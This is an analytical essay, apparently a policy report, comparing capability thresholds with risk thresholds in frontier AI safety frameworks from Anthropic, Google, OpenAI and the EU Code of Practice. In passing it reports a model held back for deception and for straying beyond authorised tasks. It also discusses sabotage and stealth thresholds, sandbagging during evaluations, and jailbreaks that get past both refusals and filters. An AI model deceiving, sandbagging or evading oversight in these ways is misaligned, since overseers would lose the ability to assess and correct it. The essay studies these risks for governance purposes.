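The policy worked here much as its supporters would want, since doubt led to more protection. The burden of the precaution was also manageable. The new classifiers blocked a narrow range of information about biological weapons and needed only moderate extra computing, and Anthropic could switch them off if later tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

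Doubt is harder to resolve this way when the next set of protections is expensive or undefined. In February 2026 the difficult threshold was AI R&D-4, which a model reaches once it can do the whole job of an entry-level Anthropic researcher who works remotely. Anthropic could have ruled this ability out if Claude Opus 4.6 had scored below certain benchmark cutoffs, but the model had roughly reached them. The company still concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, though it relied mainly on staff impressions and an internal survey.

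METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey of 16 people in its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The key question was whether Opus 4.6 could stand in for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was a chance below 50%, which covers both a negligible chance and one near 50%. Five people first chose a higher answer. Anthropic followed up and reported that they had been thinking of a different threshold or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection, but METR learned that one of the five had never directly answered the question.

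METR judged the evidence inadequate but agreed that the risk of a catastrophe through automated research was very low. It based that agreement on its own tests and on months of public use without a credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of research. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, reached a similarly mixed verdict, that Anthropic was right to release the model under ASL-3 but that its process for deciding was breaking down.

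In a statement on 10 February, Anthropic conceded that confidently ruling out the threshold was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a report on the risk of sabotage for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold. The company could not settle the question of capability to its own satisfaction, so it turned to an argument about risk. Its report on Opus 4.6 put the risk of sabotage at "very low but not negligible".

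Biology raised the same problem. In its account of the rewrite, Anthropic (2026) explains that by 2026 its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the test results did not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are released before they finish. Anthropic had hoped that a crossed threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but found that its own uncertainty weakened the case.

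Supporters of capability thresholds have two good replies. The first is that the burden of proof can be put on the developer, as in version 2.0, so that an unclear result triggers protection. This worked for Opus 4. With Opus 4.6, it depended on how much evidence the company required of itself, and METR thought it required too little. The second is that a limit on deployed misuse risk also requires an uncertain estimate of the model's raw capability, plus uncertain estimates for the attackers and the safeguards.

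### When every leading model has crossed

Once all the leading models have reached a threshold, it no longer helps anyone decide which of them needs the most care. Anthropic judges that Mythos 5.1 has reached the company's threshold for known chemical and biological weapons, and OpenAI gives the same High rating to versions of GPT-5.6 that differ greatly in what they will do for a user.

A threshold that no longer tells newer models apart can still work as a minimum. A developer whose model crossed a weapons threshold two years ago still needs the protections that go with it. Developers can also add higher thresholds to distinguish the newer models, but Anthropic feared that no single company could meet the demands of the highest levels. It cited a report in which the research organisation RAND calls security against the most capable state attackers "currently not possible".

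The higher thresholds may also trigger too late. METR objects that AI could greatly speed up AI research well before it fully automates the work. If models ran all the experiments and people only chose the direction, progress might already be dangerously fast, but a threshold defined by full automation would not have been reached.

### A company can move its own thresholds

A capability threshold prevents a company from relying on an inflated view of its safeguards, but the company can still rewrite the threshold. In 2023 Anthropic promised to define its ASL-4 tests before it trained an ASL-3 model. It dropped that general commitment in version 2.1 of its policy, within two months of releasing Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. A commenter on *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asked whether the company had technically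 broken its word, since it had never determined that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has a capability can therefore take the precautions while leaving open whether its other promises apply.

Anthropic also again allowed comparison with other companies' models, which its 2023 policy had excluded. Under a footnote in version 2.2, Anthropic might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold without equivalent protections and created a serious risk for the world, because the marginal risk from its own models would then be small. In that case it would acknowledge the overall risk publicly and press the US government to regulate.

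Critics could at least see which commitment had been removed, because Anthropic published each version with a list of changes. They would find it much harder to spot an inflated estimate of how often a filter fails. A more complete remedy is to have someone other than the developer judge. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough.

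### How strong the safeguards must be

A capability threshold determines when protections must increase, but not by how much. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, a model that crossed CBRN-3 needed safeguards "robust to persistent attempts" at misuse. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, compared company policies and found no numerical criteria for meeting that standard, and no clear mapping between most of Anthropic's thresholds and specific tests.

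Putting numbers on the threshold would solve only part of the problem. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a paper from an AI policy institute, tentatively suggests limits on the risk a model would pose before any mitigation. A company that set its ASL-4 line at an annual risk of 1 in 10,000 would set its ASL-3 line a hundred times lower, at 1 in a million. Two assessors could then at least argue about the same figure. But a model with an unmitigated risk of 1 in 1,000 would need safeguards that cut the risk a thousandfold to reach 1 in a million, and a test with the safeguards removed cannot show whether they do.

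Anthropic's policy included a second test, of the model with its safeguards, from the beginning. Under the 2023 rules, the company could release an ASL-3 model only after experts had attacked it under realistic conditions, with its harmlessness training and misuse detection in place. This test determined whether the model met the standard that applied to it, which depended on the results of the test without safeguards.

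## The case for thresholds on the risk of the deployed model

Supporters of risk thresholds would limit the harm that a released model is likely to cause, because people are harmed by systems in use. A dangerous ability doesn't hurt anyone if no user can reach it and the model never uses it on its own. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), describes the premise behind this view in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writing that whether someone can misuse a model to build a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developer puts in place and how the developer tests them.

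### Limits on harm in other industries

The US aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours does not restrict how powerful an engine may be or how much fuel an aircraft may carry. Designers can meet it with imperfect parts. For example, two independent systems that each fail once in 100,000 hours will both fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours, a tenth of the rate the limit allows. This calculation doesn't hold if a single fault can disable both systems, so designers have to look for shared causes of failure.

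An AI developer under a similar limit could choose to improve its filters, vet its users or train a less capable model, as long as it showed that the result was safe enough. It would also have to look for shared causes of failure, such as a jailbreak that gets past both the model's refusals and the filters.

A limit on risk can also give different answers for different users and safeguards, while a capability threshold gives the same answer for all of them. Suppose a society will accept one successful attack every 100 years, or 0.01 a year. A version of the model with relaxed safeguards never refuses, and each attempt to misuse it has a 5% chance of success. If vetted users make only one malicious attempt every ten years, the expected number of successful attacks is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005 a year, half the limit. If the developer opens the same version to the public and people make 200 attempts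 a year, the expected number is 10 a year, a thousand times the limit. The developer could still offer the model to the public within the limit if its safeguards failed in no more than one attempt in 1,000.

### A release stopped because of behaviour

Two models with the same abilities can also behave very differently. Suppose both are expert at hacking, but one launches an unauthorised attack once in a million tasks and the other once in a thousand. Over ten million tasks, the first will launch about 10 such attacks and the second about 10,000.

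In September 2026 OpenAI held back a model because of its behaviour. Reuters reported on 28 September that the company had dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model acts as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks.

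A capability threshold would not have caught this problem, because a deceptive model and an honest one can have the same capability score. OpenAI had already made behaviour a condition for an earlier step, internal use. According to its safety overview, GPT-6 Astra had to pass an alignment evaluation before staff could use it.

Still, OpenAI's decision did not strictly apply a risk threshold, because a pass mark in an alignment test limits a tendency rather than the likelihood of harm. To work out that likelihood, the company would also need to estimate how many tasks people will give the model, how often monitoring and containment will fail, and how much damage a failure will cause. A pass mark is easier to apply because it needs none of these estimates, but it also stays the same when the model gets a million more users or access to more sensitive systems.

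### Using a risk limit to set a capability threshold

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that risk thresholds are more principled than capability thresholds because they directly specify how much risk is too much. But they thought estimates of AI risk were still too unreliable to decide most cases. They therefore recommended that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions.

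In the earlier example, if people make 200 attempts a year and the safeguards fail once in 1,000 times, 0.2 attempts a year get through. If the limit is 0.01 successes a year, each of these attempts can have at most a 0.01 / 0.2 = 5% chance of success. The developer would work out what level of model capability would give a typical attacker that chance, and set the capability threshold there. Testers could then check each new model against the threshold without estimating the number of attackers again.

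Any mistake in the estimates leads to a mistake in the capability threshold based on them. If the safeguards actually fail once in 100 times, the permitted chance of success drops from 5% to 0.5%, and the developer has set its threshold much too high. But the developer can make these estimates before it has a finished product to release, when it has less reason to bias them. It can also publish them, so that critics can see why it chose that threshold.

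Koessler and colleagues said that risk thresholds should arguably play a more direct part if risk estimates improved. They also considered regulators the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds. Later attempts to quantify the risks, such as the cyber model by Murray and colleagues, are still too rough for decisions that depend on exact figures. Under the IAPS proposal to limit risk before any mitigation, assessors would not have to estimate how well safeguards work, but they would still have to estimate how many people will attempt an attack.

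### Anthropic's "strong argument"

In February 2026 Anthropic moved further towards risk than Koessler and colleagues had recommended. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy replaced most of the fixed lists of protections for future models with a requirement to argue that the risk is low. Capability thresholds remain, but they mainly mark the point at which a developer should make the argument. Version 3.4, in force from 8 July 2026, has four of them:

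| What AI systems can do or are used for | What a developer should make a strong argument for |
|---|---|
| Significantly help people with basic technical training to make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights |
| Replace the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds of such weapons | The same, for well-funded and well-staffed groups |
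| Carry out sabotage, given wide access and heavy reliance on them | The systems will not commit sabotage that permanently and substantially raises the odds of a later global catastrophe |
| Automate or dramatically speed up research in key fields | Neither users backed by leading states nor company insiders will become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one by themselves |

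The sabotage threshold depends on deployment as well as ability. A model crosses it only if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, so the same model could cross the threshold inside an AI company but not in a simple chat product. Anthropic therefore calls the entries "capability or usage" thresholds. A developer may at first be able to argue that its model is not skilled enough for serious sabotage, but as models improve, the developer will need evidence about monitoring, limits on access and the model's tendency to deceive.

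The arguments in the right-hand column resemble the template from Koessler and colleagues, but Anthropic attaches no number to "significantly", so one company could call a doubling of a tiny risk significant while another ignored it. Anthropic says that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold or which protections will be enough. It also concedes that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good assessment.

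These are also recommendations to the industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow them alone. Its earlier policy required it to reduce the risk of its own models to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that this could make the world less safe. If a careful developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do safety research on leading models. Anthropic acknowledges that this has not yet happened but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

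Anthropic kept two commitments to delay, which apply only to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross the threshold for automated AI research. Both depend on competitors. If Anthropic has clear evidence that nobody else will soon have such a model, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all the competitors with such models can make the same argument, Anthropic will delay until it has at least matched their precautions. Neither commitment covers a close race in which some competitors are careless. That is the case that worries Anthropic, but it says only that it would strongly consider a pause.

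GovAI concluded that it was better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it would not follow. It also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Risk Reports

Anthropic applies the new approach to its own models in Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. For each threat, its staff describe what the models can do and how they behave, what protections are in place, and how much risk remains. They then explain whether the benefits justify that risk. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The policy does not set a threshold for residual risk at which they must stop.

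The 186-page second report appeared on 14 August 2026 and covers the models in use on 15 July, including an unreleased one called Model 2. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on a cybersecurity blog, notes that the report rated no risk above "low". The rating for misalignment, in which a model acts against its developers' intentions, had risen to "low" since February. The rating for automated research was also "low", but Anthropic was less sure of it because its models had reached the top of the scale on the best task-based tests.

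Anthropic had announced in February that Risk Reports would "quantify risk" across its deployed models, but these ratings are in words rather than numbers. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also uses words to grade the claims in its argument about misalignment. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that its models have a severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed, and only somewhat likely that its other measures would prevent a catastrophe if they had one.

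Two people who read these words in their everyday sense could estimate quite different risks. One might take "very unlikely" to mean 1% and "somewhat likely" to mean 70%, which gives a 1% × 30% = 0.3% chance that the misalignment exists and the measures fail. Another might choose 5% and 55%, which gives 5% × 45% = 2.25%, more than seven times as much.

Verbal ratings can also hide changes in risk. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) gave its model Claude Mythos Preview the same overall risk rating as previous models, "very low", while reporting that the risk was higher. In June, Anthropic corrected the summary of the safety tests for Mythos 5 from "low" to "very low", because the main text used the lower rating. Seven weeks later, the August report rated the risk from misalignment as "low".

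### A threshold at a factor of two

Among the threats it considers, Anthropic has come closest to setting a numerical threshold for automated research. One way to cross it is for AI capabilities to advance at twice the normal rate, with automation plausibly the main cause. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, it would grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) at the doubled rate. Version 3.4 clarifies that a steady overall pace does not count, even if progress would have slowed without AI.

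In the public version of the August report, Anthropic put the effect of AI on its research at less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version, where its central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

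METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a model near or over a capability threshold may still pose little danger in actual use, which supports the case for assessing risk directly. They also show a weakness in reporting a result as "below two" when the estimate is 1.97 and the uncertainty is much larger than the gap.

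On 10 November, Anthropic announced in an investor filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain. A forecast can trigger precautions before a dangerous model exists, much as early capability tests did in 2025.

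### Estimating events that have never happened

Critics object that nobody can calculate the probability of an AI catastrophe from past cases, because there have been none. Structural engineers also deal with rare failures, but they can measure steel and use decades of wind speed records. AI developers have no comparable data on how many people would attempt a biological attack, and attackers change their methods when a safeguard stops them.

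Because the basic formula multiplies its factors (attempts, the chance that safeguards fail and the chance of success), their errors compound. If each factor could be ten times too high or too low, the result could be wrong by a factor of up to 1,000. If the errors are independent, a typical combined error is still about 50-fold, because three errors of size 1 on a logarithmic scale combine to √3, or about 1.7, and 10 to the power of 1.7 is about 50.

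Such an estimate can't show whether a risk is slightly under or slightly over the limit. But it is enough for clear cases, such as the permissive version in the earlier example, which was a thousand times over the limit when the developer opened it to the public. A company that sets a capability threshold has to make the same guess, but does so implicitly. If the company requires strong protections once a model can help a science graduate, but not when it can help only a specialist, the company has assumed something about how many of each would attempt an attack.

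This reply justifies making the estimates, but not deciding close cases on them alone. The cautious arrangement that Koessler and colleagues proposed is therefore still useful.

### The developer judges its own safeguards

A company that limits deployed risk has to estimate how well its own protections work, and it can be wrong without knowing it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an example from the August report. Anthropic first released models with filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but the filters did not run on traffic from its contractors until April 2026. In February, the company had rated the risk from known weapons without knowing about the gap, and it later downgraded that verdict.

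The gap undermines the estimate. Better testing of the model could not have prevented this, because Anthropic was wrong about which traffic the filters covered. The filters may have worked as well as Anthropic believed on the traffic they did cover. The gap does not prove that anyone came close to building a weapon, and contractors are a much smaller group than the public.

Anthropic reported the error itself. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz, who had criticised the company's earlier capability decisions, called the report a moderately positive update, assuming Anthropic was not silently leaving out the worst. Readers cannot check that assumption, and GovAI had warned early on that Risk Reports rely largely on self-reporting.

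Outside review helps only as far as reviewers can see and publish the evidence. For their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of the report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

METR had much more access when it examined automated research, but the public did not. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and list what it could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so outsiders cannot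 assume that they would have agreed with METR's conclusions.

The policy requires a full external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and has significant redactions, or when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee Anthropic, asks for one. The reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic. Since autumn 2026 Anthropic has also worked with embedded evaluators, outsiders who are meant to have access similar to an employee's. These arrangements address the problem directly, but Anthropic still makes the final decision.

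That decision can change quickly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that in mid-August Anthropic insisted its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. OpenAI paused some of its model work a few days later. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that on 30 November Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its models had advanced in the meantime, so both judgements may have been reasonable when Anthropic made them. A fixed limit would have let outsiders compare the two judgements.

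### Marginal risk and the least careful developer

Many companies want to count only the marginal risk of a release. They argue, reasonably, that if anyone can download an equally capable model with no safeguards, withholding a new one prevents little harm and deprives honest users of its benefits.

But if every developer reasons this way, the total risk can grow without any of them breaking a limit. Suppose a release may add up to 0.5 percentage points to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten releases that each add 0.4 points would all pass, and together add 4 points. Each release also becomes part of the baseline for the next. If one careless company publishes a dangerous model, its competitors can remove their own safeguards and claim that this adds almost no risk.

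Estimates of marginal risk therefore depend heavily on the baseline. Anthropic left rivals' models out of its baseline in 2023. Version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy allows it to take other AI systems into account, but it must acknowledge when its own models pose a significant absolute risk, even if they add little to the total. If it considers the risk from the whole industry high and justifies going ahead partly by marginal risk, it must describe its competitors' models and protections, explain how the comparison affected its decision, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the Risk Report.

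These conditions make the reasoning visible and harder to use casually. They do not limit the total risk, and no company could enforce such a limit on its competitors. A regulator could apply one absolute limit to every developer, so that none could use a careless rival as an excuse. Amodei's outline for US legislation would do part of this. It includes compulsory risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI may improve itself. He describes Anthropic's first steps in this direction as voluntary and unilateral. The pause in November was a precaution that Anthropic's policy allows but requires only in the two cases that depend on competitors.

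## The case for two thresholds, and how current frameworks apply it

Supporters of two thresholds would set one for what a model can do without safeguards and another for the residual risk, which is the risk that remains with safeguards in place. A developer whose model crosses the first threshold must add protections, and nobody may use the model unless its residual risk is below the second. The developer would keep a separate margin for each threshold, because the two measurements can be wrong in different ways.

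Each threshold would cover something the other doesn't. Developers can measure a model's capability before they have a product to release, and the limit on residual risk determines how good the safeguards must be.

Most large developers already describe their rules in roughly these terms. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, June 2025) surveyed the frameworks of the Forum's members, which included Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and found two kinds of threshold, used in sequence. An "enabling capability threshold" marks an ability that could make extreme harm possible if the developer released the model without additional safeguards. An acceptable training or deployment threshold then determines whether the developer may release the model, or train it further, with safeguards added. At this second stage, Amazon asked whether its safeguards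 would stop malicious actors from reliably drawing out the dangerous ability. Meta's decision depended on how it planned to release the model, because open weights carry different risks from a closed product.

According to the Forum, this order keeps developers from paying for safeguards long before they need them, and from starting on them too late.

### A margin on each measurement

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a developer limits successful attacks to 0.01 a year and expects 200 attempts. It requires extra safeguards once a model gives each attempt a 5% chance of success. The developer estimates from tests that the chance is 2%, and its standard safeguards fail in one attempt out of 1,000. The expected number of successful attacks is 200 × 0.001 × 0.02 = 0.004 a year, so the model appears to be below both thresholds.

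The developer also knows from its own record that outsiders have sometimes got three times as much out of its models as its testers did, and that its safeguards have failed up to ten times as often after release as before. Allowing for the first margin raises the chance of success to 6%, which crosses the capability threshold. Allowing for both raises the expected number of attacks to 200 × 0.01 × 0.06 = 0.12 a year, twelve times the limit. To release the model, the developer would need safeguards that fail in its own tests no more than about once in 12,000 attempts.

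Separate margins also show where better evidence would help most. New tests that confirmed the 2% figure would lower the estimate from 0.12 to 0.04, while tests that confirmed that safeguards fail only once in 1,000 attempts would lower it to 0.012, so this developer should spend its time testing the safeguards.

A developer that applies the two thresholds in sequence can release a model either because it falls below the capability threshold or because its safeguards are good enough. This makes sense for misuse, because a model too weak to help an attacker remains too weak even if its filters fail. But if the capability test misses a dangerous ability, nobody assesses whether the safeguards can contain it.

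### Pairing danger with protection

SaferAI, a French non-profit that works on AI risk management, has proposed linking the two measurements more tightly. Its 2025 framework (Campos et al.) pairs key risk indicators, which measure danger (for example, a model's score on hacking tasks), with key control indicators, which measure protection (for example, the share of attacks that the filters stop). An AI company first states how much risk it will tolerate, then works out, for each level of danger, the protection needed to keep the risk within that tolerance.

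With the same limit of 0.01 successful attacks a year and 200 attempts, a model that gives attackers a 5% chance of success needs safeguards that fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts. At a 20% chance, the safeguards must fail no more than once in 4,000 attempts, and at 50%, no more than once in 10,000. A company with a single capability threshold at 5% might require the same safeguards in all three cases.

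If the company fixes these pairs before it tests a model, it will also find it harder to relax the requirement after seeing the results. The calculation still requires estimates of how many people will attempt an attack and how a test score translates into a real-world chance of success. An error in the second estimate would make every pair wrong in the same direction.

### Google's Frontier Safety Framework

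Version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, published on 17 April 2026, follows the two-threshold order closely. Its main capability thresholds, called Critical Capability Levels, each describe the minimum capability at which a model could cause severe harm with no protections in place. The levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. Google has placed Tracked Capability Levels below some of them, for harm that is significant but not severe.

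Google begins with an inherent risk assessment of what the model could do without safeguards. Before the first outside release of a new frontier model, testers run "early warning evaluations" to see how close it is to each level. They try to give the model suitable tools and enough computing time, because other people may work harder than Google to draw out its abilities. But Google doesn't expect anyone to try much harder than it does to use the model for AI research, so there it may also judge the model by how much Google's own research has sped up.

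Later versions of a model need a full new assessment only if they are materially more capable and the gain could undermine Google's reasons for accepting the risk. Google may also skip the assessment for a small release to trusted testers, if the people responsible accept the residual risk on the assumption that the model has reached a capability level.

Google sets an alert threshold slightly below each Critical Capability Level. The gap between them is a safety buffer, meant to cover the progress models could make before the next assessment. For example, if a score of 100 on a test marked the critical level and models gained 15 points between assessments, the alert threshold would have to be 85. If progress doubled, it would have to be 70. Google plans to adjust its alert thresholds or test more often when progress speeds up.

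This buffer accounts for growth in ability but not for tests that underestimate it. If the test underestimates ability by 10 points, the alert in the faster scenario should be set at 60. Google describes no separate allowance for such underestimates and relies on doing the tests well.

When a model sets off an alert, Google draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. If the company judges the risk acceptable and the model still far from the critical level, it may move the alert threshold instead. This is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it also lets the company move the threshold after a model has crossed it.

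When a model reaches a level, Google carries out a residual risk assessment. It considers how well the safeguards resist attack and whether someone could disable them, how much the model might improve after the assessment, how many people will have access, how often people have tried this kind of misuse, and what other public models offer. At a Critical Capability Level, but not at a tracked level, Google must also write a safety case, which is an argument that colleagues or outsiders can assess, showing how the safeguards have reduced the severe risk to an acceptable level.

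"The appropriate governance function", which Google's framework does not identify, then decides whether to accept the risk. It may approve the release if the evidence suggests that safeguards have reduced the added likelihood of harm "to an acceptable level". Google does not quantify that level, and it acknowledges that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis.

Acceptance also depends on how well Google protects the model's weights. Google recommends a security level for each Critical Capability Level, on a scale adapted from RAND. For weapons, cyber and manipulation, it recommends level 2+, which should withstand well-resourced criminals and insiders. It recommends level 3 for a model that has substantially accelerated AI progress, and level 4 for one that can fully automate the work of a Google research team. But Google may judge weaker security adequate if it matches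 the security of comparable models, or decide that the benefits of publishing the weights outweigh the risks.

### Misuse rules that begin at release

Google's requirement that the misuse risk remaining after safeguards be acceptable applies only to external deployment. Staff may use and develop a model that has reached the cyber or weapons level before it meets this requirement, because Google considers background checks and access restrictions enough to deal with insiders who might misuse it. The security condition still applies to internal use.

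That reasoning covers people, but an internal model can also do harm on its own. Google addresses this through its levels for AI research and for stealth, the ability to get around basic oversight. Once a model reaches either level, Google has to assess the risk before "high-risk" internal uses as well, such as building security infrastructure or automating research. For the stealth level, Google can also accept the risk if it finds the model very unlikely to have the relevant harmful tendencies. This is one of the few places where a current framework makes propensity part of the release decision.

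Even these rules exempt further development. The Hugging Face incident happened during an OpenAI test of unreleased models. A company that followed Google's rules might well have classed that test as development. The rules would then not have required a decision about residual risk, so protection would have depended on the security of the company's research systems.

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

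Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability thresholds each for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A model at the Critical level could create a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

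OpenAI tries to measure the most an attacker could get out of the model. Testers use the model's strongest settings, the best supporting tools they have, and a version that almost never refuses for safety reasons, which may mean training a separate variant. If the company plans to publish the weights, the testers should also fine-tune the model.

OpenAI treats even this result as a lower bound, since people keep finding better ways to draw out a model's abilities. It promises to account for this uncertainty but does not say how much higher than the measured score it will assume the true capability is. Its most specific guidance concerns sandbagging, when a model performs worse in a test than it would in real use. If testers can't overcome sandbagging, they should use a conservative upper bound on what the model would have scored without it.

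OpenAI runs automated tests first. For each test, it chooses in advance a score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The results go in a Capabilities Report to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders. The panel can conclude that the model has or has not crossed the threshold, or order slower studies, such as laboratory trials or outside testing.

If a model reaches High, OpenAI staff write a separate Safeguards Report. They list the plausible ways severe harm could occur and match each to one or more safeguards. For each safeguard, they choose how to measure its effectiveness and what result it must achieve. OpenAI considers misuse by malicious users separately from harm that a misaligned model might cause by itself. To address misuse, the company can argue that malicious users cannot get the dangerous help, that monitors will catch them in time, or that only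 people it trusts have access. To address misalignment, it can rely on evidence that the model behaves well, on oversight, or on limits to what the model can reach.

The panel then judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision and can do so without the panel. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it.

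Before 2025, OpenAI checked its safeguards partly by rerunning the capability tests with the safeguards switched on. Version 2 abandons this approach as "flawed". A model that refuses every question in a fixed test may still answer someone who rephrases the question or tries a thousand times. OpenAI now uses evidence such as attacks by expert red-teamers, rewards for jailbreaks and the time it takes to fix them. The change supports the idea that capability and residual risk need different kinds of measurement.

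OpenAI's rules cover more internal use than Google's misuse rules do. OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use of a model with High cyber capability. For a model with High self-improvement capability, it requires only security controls, although internal use matters most for self-improvement.

At Critical, safeguards must be sufficient during development, whatever OpenAI plans to release. Version 2 contains no standard for these safeguards and requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified one. Until then, the threshold acts as a ceiling on capability, because no existing safeguard would allow development to continue. However, OpenAI can lift the halt by writing the standard, and the framework does not specify how demanding the standard must be or who outside the company should approve it.

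OpenAI expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that a revision was under way and said the company needed an approach extending beyond the existing framework, with safeguards for training as well as deployment. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that the company was already rewriting the document. On 1 September, OpenAI designated Astra as its first Critical model, in cybersecurity.

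OpenAI does not appear to have finished the rewrite by late November. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September) describes the company as still working on a framework to codify its new practices and building towards full safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November) sets out separate protections for research, internal deployment and release. Version 2 therefore remains the main public statement of OpenAI's thresholds, although the company's practice has moved beyond it.

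### The EU Code of Practice

Companies that sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing systemic risk.

Under the chapter, a company must define measurable risk tiers for each systemic risk it identifies. The tiers must describe model capabilities, and may also include propensities, risk estimates or other suitable measures. At least one tier must be above the level the model has reached. Where tiers don't suit a risk, the company may use other criteria if it justifies them.

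The company then has to decide whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, with a safety margin. The margin must allow for the possibility that the danger grows after the assessment, that the tests failed to bring out the model's full ability, and that someone gets round or disables the safeguards. If the company doesn't find the risk acceptable, it has to take further measures before going ahead, such as restricting or withdrawing the model.

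This account of margins is more complete than Google's or OpenAI's because it covers errors in both the capability tests and the safeguards. But the Code requires only that the margin be "appropriate", so a company can claim to comply whether it adds 10% to its estimate or multiplies it by ten.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company meets the Code and California's law. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation for OpenAI's own rules. The new framework defines three tiers each for cyber, weapons and loss of control. It has no tiers for harmful manipulation, because OpenAI thinks monitoring after release works better for this risk than testing beforehand.

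OpenAI gives one example of a safety margin. When it can't rule out that a model has reached a threshold, it treats the model as having reached it. This sensibly requires evidence that the model is below the threshold, but it doesn't specify how strong that evidence must be. The example covers only capability. OpenAI also promises appropriate margins for residual risk but gives no example of one.

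The tiers seem to come largely from the Preparedness Framework. For cyber and weapons, the middle and top tiers closely match that framework's High and Critical levels, in places word for word. Yet the Governance Framework covers much smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident. If OpenAI had calculated its tiers from a limit on harm, including much smaller disasters should have produced lower tiers. The match suggests that the company chose the capabilities directly and attached the harm afterwards.

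Another problem with the cyber scale is that its top tier is almost the same as the definition of Critical that Astra met in September. Unless OpenAI has since added a fourth tier, its published scale no longer has the unreached tier that the Code requires.

### California's SB 53

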